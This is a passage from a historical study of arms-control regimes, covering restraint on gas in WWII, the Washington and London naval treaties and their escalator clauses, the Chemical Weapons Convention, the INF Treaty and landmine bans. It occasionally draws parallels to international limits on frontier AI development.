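When war broke out in 1939, Britain and France declared that they would observe the Protocol if Germany did, and Germany gave a matching assurance. Italy exchanged similar pledges. These declarations repeated the reservations of the 1920s in plainer terms, since each government promised restraint but kept its right to retaliate.

Bunn's account of the internal decisions relies on a 1968 study by Frederic Brown, an American army officer who had read many of the British papers. British leaders considered using gas if they could not stop an invasion by other means. Brown concluded that they held back mainly because they feared German retaliation. He named three restraints on Germany: fear of retaliation, dislike of gas among important military and civilian leaders, and a lack of preparation, which he attributed partly to that dislike and partly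 to the Versailles ban on manufacture. The ban was an unequal rule that the victors had imposed on one country, yet it seems to have helped restrain Germany long after Germany had repudiated it.

Brown argued that the Protocol played a supporting role by strengthening soldiers' existing distaste for gas and giving them an excuse not to spend money on it. This is probably about right. Soviet diplomats later gave the Protocol much more credit, while American officials preferred to credit Roosevelt's threats of retaliation.

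The main change since 1915 was that armies no longer expected gas to decide a war. The legal boundary had changed less. The new ban closed the loophole for gas released from cylinders and dropped the general participation clause, but neither improvement would have stopped a government that expected gas to give it a decisive advantage.

### Status, military culture and retaliation

If deterrence explains restraint, a state will use gas on an enemy who cannot retaliate and hold back from one who can, whatever treaties either has signed. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to ideas about status. He traces how refusing to use gas became part of what it meant to be a civilized nation, which left people whom Europeans considered uncivilized with weaker protection. Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that each military's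 culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, explains British and German restraint better than the strategic situation or international rules do. On his account, an army that dislikes gas would neglect it even against a helpless enemy, while one that believes in gas would be tempted to use it whoever the enemy is.

The colonial cases don't help us choose between Price's explanation and deterrence. The people of the Rif and the Ethiopians could not retaliate, and their attackers regarded them as uncivilized, so both explanations predict that they would be gassed. Ethiopia's case is evidence against a purely legal explanation, because its treaty signature protected it so little.

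The eastern front is a better test of whether status or the threat of retaliation protected soldiers from gas. Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as racially inferior and fought the Soviet Union with extreme brutality. If status decided who was safe from gas, Soviet troops should have been the first target. Yet apart from a few reported incidents, Germany did not use gas against them in battle, and the Soviet Union and its allies could have retaliated in kind. Germany did murder enormous numbers of prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, most of them Jews. This was genocide rather than combat, and the rules on weapons in war were not written to address it. But it shows that Germany's restraint on the battlefield did not come from a general unwillingness to kill people with gas.

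Deterrence explains American restraint less well. By 1945 Germany was beaten, and Japan had little gas and its cities were vulnerable to attack. American planners considered using gas against Japanese troops in the Pacific, but the joint chiefs never recommended it to the president. The United States was not a party to the Protocol, and American propaganda had hardly treated the Japanese as fellow members of the civilized world. Bunn thinks military men's personal and institutional distaste for gas probably played a major role, which is close to Legro's argument. Roosevelt's public promise not to use gas first was another obstacle. Mercy toward the enemy is a poor explanation, since the same government firebombed Japanese cities and then used atomic bombs.

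Legro's account fits Japan less well. The Japanese army had made gas, trained with it and used it for years, so a culture hostile to the weapon cannot explain the order of July 1941. Italy, similarly, had used mustard gas freely in Ethiopia but did not use gas on British forces when the two countries fought in Africa from 1940. In both cases the choice matched the enemy's ability to retaliate more closely than it matched any habit of the army. Military culture seems to explain why some states did not use gas even when it might have given them an advantage, while deterrence better explains why states that did use it were so selective. Price's account helps explain why other governments tolerated that selectiveness.

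Italy and Japan had gas stocks, trained units and recent practice, but they did not use gas against enemies who could retaliate. This also counts against the suspicion that a weapon kept for outsiders will eventually be turned on insiders, since those conditions should have made that likely. The failure of 1915 did not follow that pattern either, because it began in Europe with no earlier gas war against outsiders.

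China eventually got some protection from a stronger ally's threat. In June 1942, after Chinese appeals, Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". A year later he extended the warning to the other Axis powers. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* observes that American practice did not always match these declarations. The United States did not retaliate with gas for the reported attacks in China. Early in 1942 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had wanted to say nothing, apparently because he doubted that the country was ready to carry out such a threat.

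In 1944 Japan falsely told Washington through neutral diplomats that it had not used gas, and said it would not use it if the Allies also abstained. Japanese records cited by Bunn attribute the decision to a legal obligation, Japan's small stockpile and the exposure of its home islands to attack. The legal obligation had existed in some form since 1900, but the danger to the home islands was new.

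## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and their escape clauses

The naval treaties limited the warships a state could build and own and contained few rules about how it used them, whereas the gas protocol of 1925 restricted only use. The naval treaties are therefore a closer parallel to limits on building AI than bans on use are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1922 treaty's list of named ships to be scrapped, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the treaty's exit terms.

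The main danger of limiting what members may own is that an outsider will keep building while they hold back. The 1930 and 1936 treaties therefore included escalator clauses, which let members exceed a limit if an outsider exceeded it. Some AI companies' safety policies now contain similar terms, called competitor clauses.

### Five navies at Washington

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. According to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), no member could build or buy a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, or arm one with guns of more than 16 inches in calibre. The treaty named the capital ships each member could keep and, with a few exceptions, barred members from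 starting new ones for ten years. After that, replacements had to fit within a total tonnage for each fleet.

| Member | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The 1922 Washington treaty limited the total capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

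Five members were enough because they owned almost all the world's battleships, and the Versailles treaty already restricted Germany's navy. Most other countries could get a modern battleship only by ordering one from a member's shipyard. The treaty limited that route by forbidding members to transfer warships to foreign navies or to build ships for outsiders that were larger than members could have. Battleships also suited a treaty because they are easy to define and hard to hide, according to 19FortyFive.

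The treaty's members shifted their competition to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers or submarines a navy could have. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan took particular advantage of such gaps to make up for their smaller battle fleets.

### The escalator clause of 1930

The Washington treaty had no escalator clause, but a member that felt threatened could ask for a conference, and a member at war could suspend most of its obligations after giving notice. In Part III of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy joined other parts of the treaty but not Part III.

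Article 21, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, let any of the three members of Part III exceed its limits if it thought that new construction by a power outside Part III materially affected its security. The member first had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which class and why. They could then increase their own tonnage in proportion. The outside powers most likely to trigger the clause were France and Italy, which had signed the same treaty.

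Article 21 loosened the members' limits only by the amount that one of them requested, whereas a general participation clause releases every member completely. However, the member making the request was the sole judge of its own needs.

In late 1936, shortly before the limits expired, Britain invoked Article 21 to keep five cruisers. On 29 December, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito announced that Japan would respond by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*. According to a U.S. State Department record, Japan also planned to use the clause to keep some overage submarines, and American officials welcomed this as a convenient solution. The clause worked smoothly, but only a few ageing vessels were involved.

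### Japan leaves

By then Japan was about to leave the whole system. The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty at the earliest possible date.

In an accompanying note, Ambassador Saito called for an end to the ratio system and denied that Japan had any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Japan had asked the other members to give notice jointly, but none agreed.

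R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the treaty to illustrate how one party can leave and build what it likes while its former partners remain constrained. This is only partly right, because Japan's notice released its partners on the same day it released Japan. Three of them remained under limits in 1937 because they had chosen to sign a new treaty without Japan.

Japanese designers began work on a new battleship before the treaty ended. In 1934 and 1935 they prepared 24 designs of 49,000 to 68,000 tons, according to Navypedia. By October 1935 they had settled on nine 46-centimetre (about 18-inch) guns. They expected the locks of the Panama Canal to keep American battleships smaller.

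Designing a battleship above the treaty's size limit broke no rule, because the treaty limited only building and acquiring such ships. Japan began building the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937 and its sister ship, the *Musashi*, on 29 March 1938, according to *Yamato class battleships*. The *Yamato* came to about 65,000 metric tons, nearly twice the old limit, but the limit had stopped binding Japan ten months before work started, so this was a lawful exit rather than a breach.

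### A gun limit that needed Japan's consent

Japan walked out of the next naval conference when the other powers refused its demand for a common upper limit on fleet size. The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty on 25 March 1936. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty no longer limited total tonnage. The treaty still limited the size and guns of individual ships and required members to tell each other what they were building.

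The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14. Under the terms reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not agreed to 14 by 1 April 1937.

In January 1937 Britain pressed Japan to say whether it would accept a 14-inch limit on guns for new ships. Britain planned to tell Japan that the other main naval powers, including Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union, had agreed to the limit, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed, according to Hull's summary in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan replied that it would not accept limits on types of ship and gun without limits on numbers. The Japanese press argued more specifically that the 14-inch rule would preserve Japan's inferiority,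 because Britain would keep its existing 15-inch guns and the United States had three ships with 16-inch guns to Japan's two, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

This was a reasonable complaint, although Japan had already chosen 18-inch guns. Japan formally declined on 27 March, five days before the deadline. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, reported the refusal to Parliament eleven days later (Hansard).

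The delay hurt Britain most. It had to order guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, so it ordered 14-inch guns for three more ships, as Navy General Board recounts. The Americans were on a later schedule. In June 1937 they again asked the other Washington powers to keep to 14 inches, but they eventually gave their own new ships 16-inch guns, and the limit Britain had followed never took effect.

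### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Japan's departure also cut off information. In June 1937 the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that Britain and Japan no longer exchanged details of what they were building (Hansard). Japan even officially called the *Yamato*'s 46-centimetre gun a 40-centimetre gun, according to NavWeaps.

On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for explicit assurances that reports of oversized ships were false, and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action. Japan refused a week later. Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* reported that a Japanese Admiralty official said such an assurance would be a step back toward the "yoke of the ratio system".

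Under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, if a non-party authorized, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each member could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the other members how far it meant to go and why, consult them, and wait three months.

The members could not prove that Japan had built such a ship. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He thought Japan's refusal to give information was the real threat to American security. France could not confirm the reports either. According to a memorandum by the State Department official Pierrepont Moffat, Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, preferred to rely on Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance. But that article only let members change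 their building programmes for the current year and did not lift the size limit.

They invoked Article 25 anyway and gave notice on 31 March. The reports were correct, since the *Yamato* had been under construction for almost five months, but the members had used a clause about an outsider's ships without being able to show that the ships existed. This loose standard of proof let members escape a limit on suspicion, though a stricter one would have rewarded Japan for its secrecy.

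They then had to agree on a new limit. The United States at first wanted none, which France feared would set off competition among the navies of continental Europe. *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador* promised that France would keep to the old limits as long as no continental European power exceeded them. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reported from the talks in April that British officials argued that even a high limit was better than none. Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take much larger ships.

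In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States could accept, with no limit as the alternative. On 30 June, the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Germany accepted the same terms in a parallel agreement with Britain. Duff Cooper told Parliament that the tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard).

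### Who set the new level

The events of 1938 can be read as the treaty coping with strain in an orderly way. The members gave reasons, negotiated and replaced one limit with another. Without the escalator clause, they would have had to either abandon the treaty or stay at 35,000 tons while Japan built without limits, and they might not have signed in 1936 at all. France and Britain also showed more restraint than the new limit required, which suggests that the treaty still mattered to them.

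A less favourable reading, which the gun limit supports, is that one outsider set the level for everyone. By the British account, Japan was the only major naval power opposed to 14 inches, and its refusal was enough to raise the limit for all the others. In January 1937 the British also warned Japan that the whole treaty system could collapse if Japan's building led others to invoke the clause on outsiders' ships.

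The tonnage limit fits this second reading less well. Japan gave the members a reason to reopen the limit but did not determine the new figure. The British and Americans thought Japan's ships would be at least 43,000 tons, far below their actual size. Hull said 45,000 tons came from a careful study of American needs. Navy General Board adds that by late 1937 the US Navy was already considering faster battleships, and the first sketches came out at just over 49,000 tons. The new limit was therefore the least the most demanding member would accept. Britain, which could not easily build ships that large, had to agree to it or have no limit.

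The two clauses failed to restrain escalation for different reasons. The gun clause had a fixed fallback of 16 inches, so nobody could cite Japan's refusal as grounds for demanding 18-inch guns, but Japan alone decided whether the fallback applied. Article 25 gave Japan no veto but had no fallback, so the members had to bargain over how far to exceed the original limits. A clause with a fixed second limit that took effect only on good evidence might have avoided both problems, although Japan's secrecy would have made that evidence hard to get.

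### A member that became an outsider

Both escalator clauses covered threats from outside the agreement. By 1938 the most important outsider was Japan, a founding member that had left because of terms it had once accepted. In 1922 Katō thought a lower fleet ratio was worth accepting if the treaty also limited the Americans. By 1934 his successors saw the same ratio as a mark of inferiority. An escalator clause could not address that grievance, because it only helped the remaining members respond after Japan had left.

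Germany and the Soviet Union had never joined the Washington treaty, but by 1937 both had accepted similar limits on ship size through agreements with Britain. However, Navy General Board says that of the six powers then designing or building battleships, only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits. Governments rarely accused each other of cheating, because an accusation was serious and the evidence was poor.

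The naval treaties are weak support for the view that limits erode because they leave outsiders free, since in 1922 no outsider had a battle fleet that could threaten the members. Japan would probably have left just as soon if every state in the world had signed a treaty with the same ratios. The treaties also fit poorly with the view that states will not give up a weapon they find useful. Naval staffs still thought battleships would decide wars at sea, but their governments stopped building most of them for well over a decade. This saved the governments a great deal of money, which made restraint easier.

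Equal tonnage might have kept Japan in the treaty system, but the other powers had reasons to refuse. The United States had two oceans to cover and Britain had a worldwide empire, so a Japanese fleet of equal size would have been stronger than either of theirs in the western Pacific. Japan was also designing the *Yamato* while still asking for equality, and nothing suggests it would have given up the ship in return for equal tonnage.

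## Chemical weapons and medium-range missiles since 1945

After the Second World War, the 1925 gas protocol still covered only wars between its parties, many of which had reserved the right to answer gas with gas. In 1993 states concluded a much broader ban on chemical weapons, which almost every country has since joined. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had banned medium-range missiles, but only for themselves. No outside power joined that treaty before it ended in 2019.

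### Gas in the Iran-Iraq War

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Iran had belonged to the Protocol since 1929 and Iraq since 1931, according to SIPRI's *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War* (1984), so both sides were insiders. Iraq gassed Iranian troops anyway. Iranian accounts put the first attacks in January 1981, but independent reports appeared only a year and a half later, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. In March 1984 a United Nations (UN) team went to Iran and confirmed that someone had used gas there.

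Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* notes that Iraq had joined the Protocol with a reservation. Like France's, it released Iraq from the ban if an enemy used gas first. In 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, claimed that Iran had used gas first. The Wilson Center observes that Iraq usually made this charge after other governments had condemned its own attacks, and The Trench calls Iraq the war's principal user of gas. In February 1984, an official Iraqi press release had compared the invaders to insects and said that Iraq had the insecticide.

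The UN Security Council responded weakly. In April 1985 its members said they were "appalled" by the use of gas on Iranian soldiers, and Iraq replied that it would use all available means, according to an Iranian letter published by Iran Watch. A March 1986 statement mentioned Iraqi forces, but no resolution blamed them. The Council's *Resolution 612 (1988)* noted that the use of gas had become more intensive than ever and condemned it without saying who was responsible. In July 1988 Aziz openly admitted that Iraq was using chemical weapons. A Los Angeles Times commentary that year, *Silent World Fuels Growth of Chemical Arsenals*, complained that hardly anyone reacted.

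Alliances probably explain this better than the old boundary of status does. Iran had few allies after its revolution, and the commentary describes the United States as a tacit ally of Iraq late in the war.

Gas was also unusually useful to Iraq. Researchers generally agree that chemical weapons bring little strategic benefit, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) treats this war as an exception in which they were arguably decisive. Iraq also faced an enemy that could not reply on the same scale, and it had little reason to expect punishment. The Protocol's exclusion of outsiders did not contribute to Iraq's use of gas.

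That exclusion mattered more for the Kurds. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, and killed several thousand people. Iraq went on gassing Kurdish villages after the ceasefire with Iran in August. On a strict reading, the Protocol did not cover those later attacks, because the victims were the government's own citizens.

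### How the 1993 convention removed the boundary

Diplomats had been negotiating a full ban for years when Iraq's attacks made it more urgent. The 1991 Gulf War added to the urgency because American and allied troops expected to face the same gas. Until then the United States had wanted protection against countries outside the treaty. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98 percent of the American stockpile within eight years, but to keep the rest until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. In May 1991 he gave up both the reserve and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

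The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, changed almost everything that had made the Protocol partial.

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom parties may not gas | Other parties | Anyone |
| Retaliation with gas | Allowed, under many reservations | Forbidden |
| Making and keeping stocks | Allowed | Forbidden; parties must destroy them |
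| Inspection | None | Routine, and on request |
| Trade with non-parties | Unaffected | Restricted |

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention commits each party "never under any circumstances" to make, keep or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so, according to a summary by India's treaty authority (NACWC, *Fundamental Provisions*). That phrase rules out both retaliation with chemical weapons and an exception for non-parties. A state can't restore either through a reservation, because the treaty doesn't allow reservations to its articles (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XXII*).

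The treaty's trade rules made it costly to stay out. Parties may not supply the most dangerous chemicals to non-parties. Since 2000 they also may not trade with non-parties in a second group of chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and can be made into mustard gas. Exports to non-parties of a third group, common industrial chemicals, require a certificate of peaceful use. The American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty partly because it would otherwise have lost customers abroad.

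Countries with little chemical industry objected to export controls in 1925, but they had less reason to once the Chemical Weapons Convention required a neighbour with gas to destroy it. Ethiopia had no promise of help in 1935, whereas the convention offers help to a party attacked or threatened with chemical weapons, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.

The convention now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Trade restrictions seem to have worked best on governments that had little interest in chemical weapons. They have not persuaded North Korea, which is thought to hold a large stockpile, or Egypt, which links its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons.

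On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that parties had now destroyed every stockpile they had declared (OPCW, 2023). Some older weapons remain. Japan left gas munitions in China in 1945, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

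### Syria before and after it joined

In August 2013 Syria was one of the few countries still outside the convention. That month its forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a Damascus suburb, killing an estimated 1,400 people. No treaty clearly protected the victims, because the Geneva Protocol, which Syria had joined, dealt with wars between states.

The people of Ghouta got a stronger response in 2013 than Iranian soldiers did in 1984, although the Iranians had a much better legal claim. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed under American and Russian pressure to join the convention and hand over its stockpile, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By then most governments treated the ban as binding on everyone, and the attacker this time was an American adversary. It is hard to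 say which mattered more, but the victims' status can't explain the stronger response, since Syrians were no closer than Iranians to the old club of "civilized" nations.

Syria declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors verified that it had destroyed all of them (OPCW, 2026). But Syria had hidden part of its programme. Its forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

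The convention's members moved more slowly. In June 2018 they voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW's investigators were still working in January 2026, when they concluded that a government helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

The extent of the hidden stock became clearer only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that inspectors had settled 7 of the 26 open questions about Syria's declaration, and that more than 100 sites might have been involved. In May inspectors found rockets of the type used at Ghouta. They also found 42 aerial bombs, and verified in August that these had been destroyed (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons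 from ousted regime*). The OPCW's Executive Council had restored Syria's rights by consensus in July (Eyon 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*).

A ban on possession should give early warning, but Syria avoided this by joining the convention with weapons already made and declaring only some of them. Inspectors suspected this from 2014 but could not prove it while the government that had hidden the weapons was still in power. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

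### Tear gas in Ukraine

The findings on Russia mostly concern CS, a tear gas that police forces use on crowds. The convention allows police to use it but forbids it as a method of warfare, so an army can break the ban with supplies that its government holds legally. Chlorine poses a similar problem because countries need it for waterworks and factories.

The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine and confirmed CS in several battlefield samples, but it did not say who had used the agent. In the March 2026 statement, its director-general explained that the organization is authorized to identify perpetrators in Syria but has no standing power to do so elsewhere. Members would have to grant that power case by case.

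Ukraine therefore ran its own investigation, with technical help from the OPCW, which published the resulting report at Ukraine's request on 17 November 2026. According to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*, the report blames Russian troops for a CS attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found the handling of the evidence met its standards. This finding does not amount to the OPCW itself blaming Russia. Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page report, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

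Eight days later Ukraine, 34 other countries and the European Union condemned Russia's use of riot-control agents. Their statement cited Ukraine's own count of more than 14,000 documented cases since 2022, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026). Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on two dates in 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. Western governments have accused Russia of using the same chemical.

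In November Russia also failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It got 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Ukraine's foreign minister, quoted by the news site Bigmir. A year earlier, a senior Chinese diplomat had complained that votes were replacing consensus in the organization (China Daily, 2025).

Near-universal membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention has changed the response to chemical attacks, but less than one might hope. When Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, the UN sent investigators and passed resolutions expressing concern. The responses to attacks in Syria and Ukraine could also draw on a permanent organization with inspectors, laboratories and members who could vote to suspend or exclude a violator. The use of force has still depended on what powerful governments were willing to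 risk. The United States bombed Syria for using gas but has not bombed Russia, which has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Russia has faced sanctions and lost its seat on the organization's Executive Council.

The excuses have changed more. Germany after Ypres, Italy in Ethiopia and Iraq in 1988 all claimed to be responding to an enemy's misconduct. Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using chemical weapons, but neither claims a right to use them in return. Despite serious breaches, no party has so far left the convention, although it allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice.

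### A missile ban for two

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, so both sides could still hit the same targets.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, about 1,850 of them Soviet. Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched them being destroyed and made short-notice visits afterwards. Each side also posted a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. These inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and each government then relied on satellites and its own intelligence.

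When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and other successor states took over its obligations, but no new power joined. In 2007 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would find it hard to stay in a treaty that did not bind its neighbours, several of which were building medium-range missiles. That October, Russia and the United States invited other countries to join at the UN General Assembly, and none accepted. They had little to gain by joining. China would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles, while Russia and the United States kept far larger nuclear arsenals. China also faced no penalty for staying out, since the treaty had no equivalent of the trade rules for chemicals.

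### Why the United States left

The American government gave notice in February 2019 and the treaty ended on 2 August. Officials gave two reasons, which people often run together.

The formal reason was that Russia had broken the treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence said that Russia had exploited a rule allowing tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. By its account, Russia tested the 9M729 that way, then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, and so developed a banned weapon. Russia denied this and put the missile's range at 480 kilometres. It also made counter-charges, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

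The other reason the United States left was China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2017 the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific told Congress that the great majority of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to withdraw from the treaty, he mentioned both Russia and China.

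The evidence better supports the Russian breach than China's missiles as the cause of the US withdrawal. The Obama administration, which did not want to leave the treaty, first publicly accused Russia of the breach in 2014. NATO's members endorsed the finding in December 2018, although many of them had wanted to keep the treaty. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, writes that the 9M729 missile triggered the withdrawal. China had been adding missiles for two decades without the United States leaving.

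But Russia's breach doesn't explain the timing very well, since the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after announcing the breach. In the meantime, Russia began deploying the missile, and a new American administration that cared more about China took office. The day after the treaty ended, the secretary of defense said he wanted to put medium-range missiles in Asia. The Army first deployed its new Typhon launcher overseas in 2024, to the Philippines. Most likely, Russia's breach gave the United States grounds to leave, and China's missiles made it less interested in saving the treaty. If Russia had complied, an American president would have had much more trouble justifying withdrawal to European allies.

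Countries outside the treaty may also have contributed to Russia's breach. Putin's 2007 complaint suggests that Russia wanted these missiles partly because its neighbours had them, although it deployed the 9M729 within range of Europe. The treaty had no escalator clause like those in the naval treaties, so neither member could lawfully match an outsider's missiles without withdrawing.

### From a moratorium to no limits

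After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and invited the United States to do the same. NATO refused because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin offered to let inspectors check that none were in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for visits to the American launchers in Romania and Poland. In early 2022 the United States said it was ready to talk about limits, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended the discussion.

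According to the Kyiv Independent, Russia's foreign ministry announced on 4 August 2025 that the conditions for the moratorium had "disappeared". The ministry pointed to Typhon exercises in the Philippines and Australia. The United States had also announced in 2024 that it would deploy long-range weapons in Germany from time to time (Meduza, *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles*, 2025). Russia's complaint about the American deployments had some merit, but Russia had shown little restraint itself. In November 2024 it had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and three days before the announcement Putin said that the missile had entered serial production.

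New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended data exchanges, but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too.

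American officials had wanted any new agreement to include China. China, which had perhaps 600 warheads in 2025, replied that the two larger powers should reduce their arsenals first. A common ceiling of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while a lower ceiling for China alone would impose an unequal ratio like the one Japan rejected in 1934.

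## Landmines and cluster munitions, 1997 to 2026

The 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines has fewer members than the Chemical Weapons Convention but far more than the INF Treaty had. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. Campaigners hoped a ban among willing states would shame the others into restraint, and for about two decades the record partly supported this hope. Then Russia mined large parts of Ukraine, and between December 2025 and February 2026 five states that border Russia left the treaty.

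### What the two treaties forbid

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it, and it can still work long after a war ends. In the mid-1990s, UN talks produced only modest limits on mines because every participating state had to agree. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

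The Ottawa Convention commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. Each party has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its mined land. Parties may not attach reservations. Like the chemical weapons ban, the treaty also protects outsiders. It does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters many small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. The treaty forbids using, making, stockpiling and transferring them. It has about 110 parties, which do not include Russia, China, the United States or Ukraine. The treaty allows a party's troops to fight alongside a non-party that uses cluster munitions, as long as they don't use the weapons themselves. Allies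 of the United States wanted this rule because they expected to keep fighting alongside American forces.

### How a ban might restrain states that never joined

Campaigners argue that the Ottawa Convention stigmatized mines even among people whose governments had not joined. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organization, told the treaty's members in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that this stigma reached "far beyond States Parties alone". Campaigners also argue that manufacturers elsewhere lose customers as each new member stops buying and selling mines, so an outsider that wants mines increasingly has to make its own.

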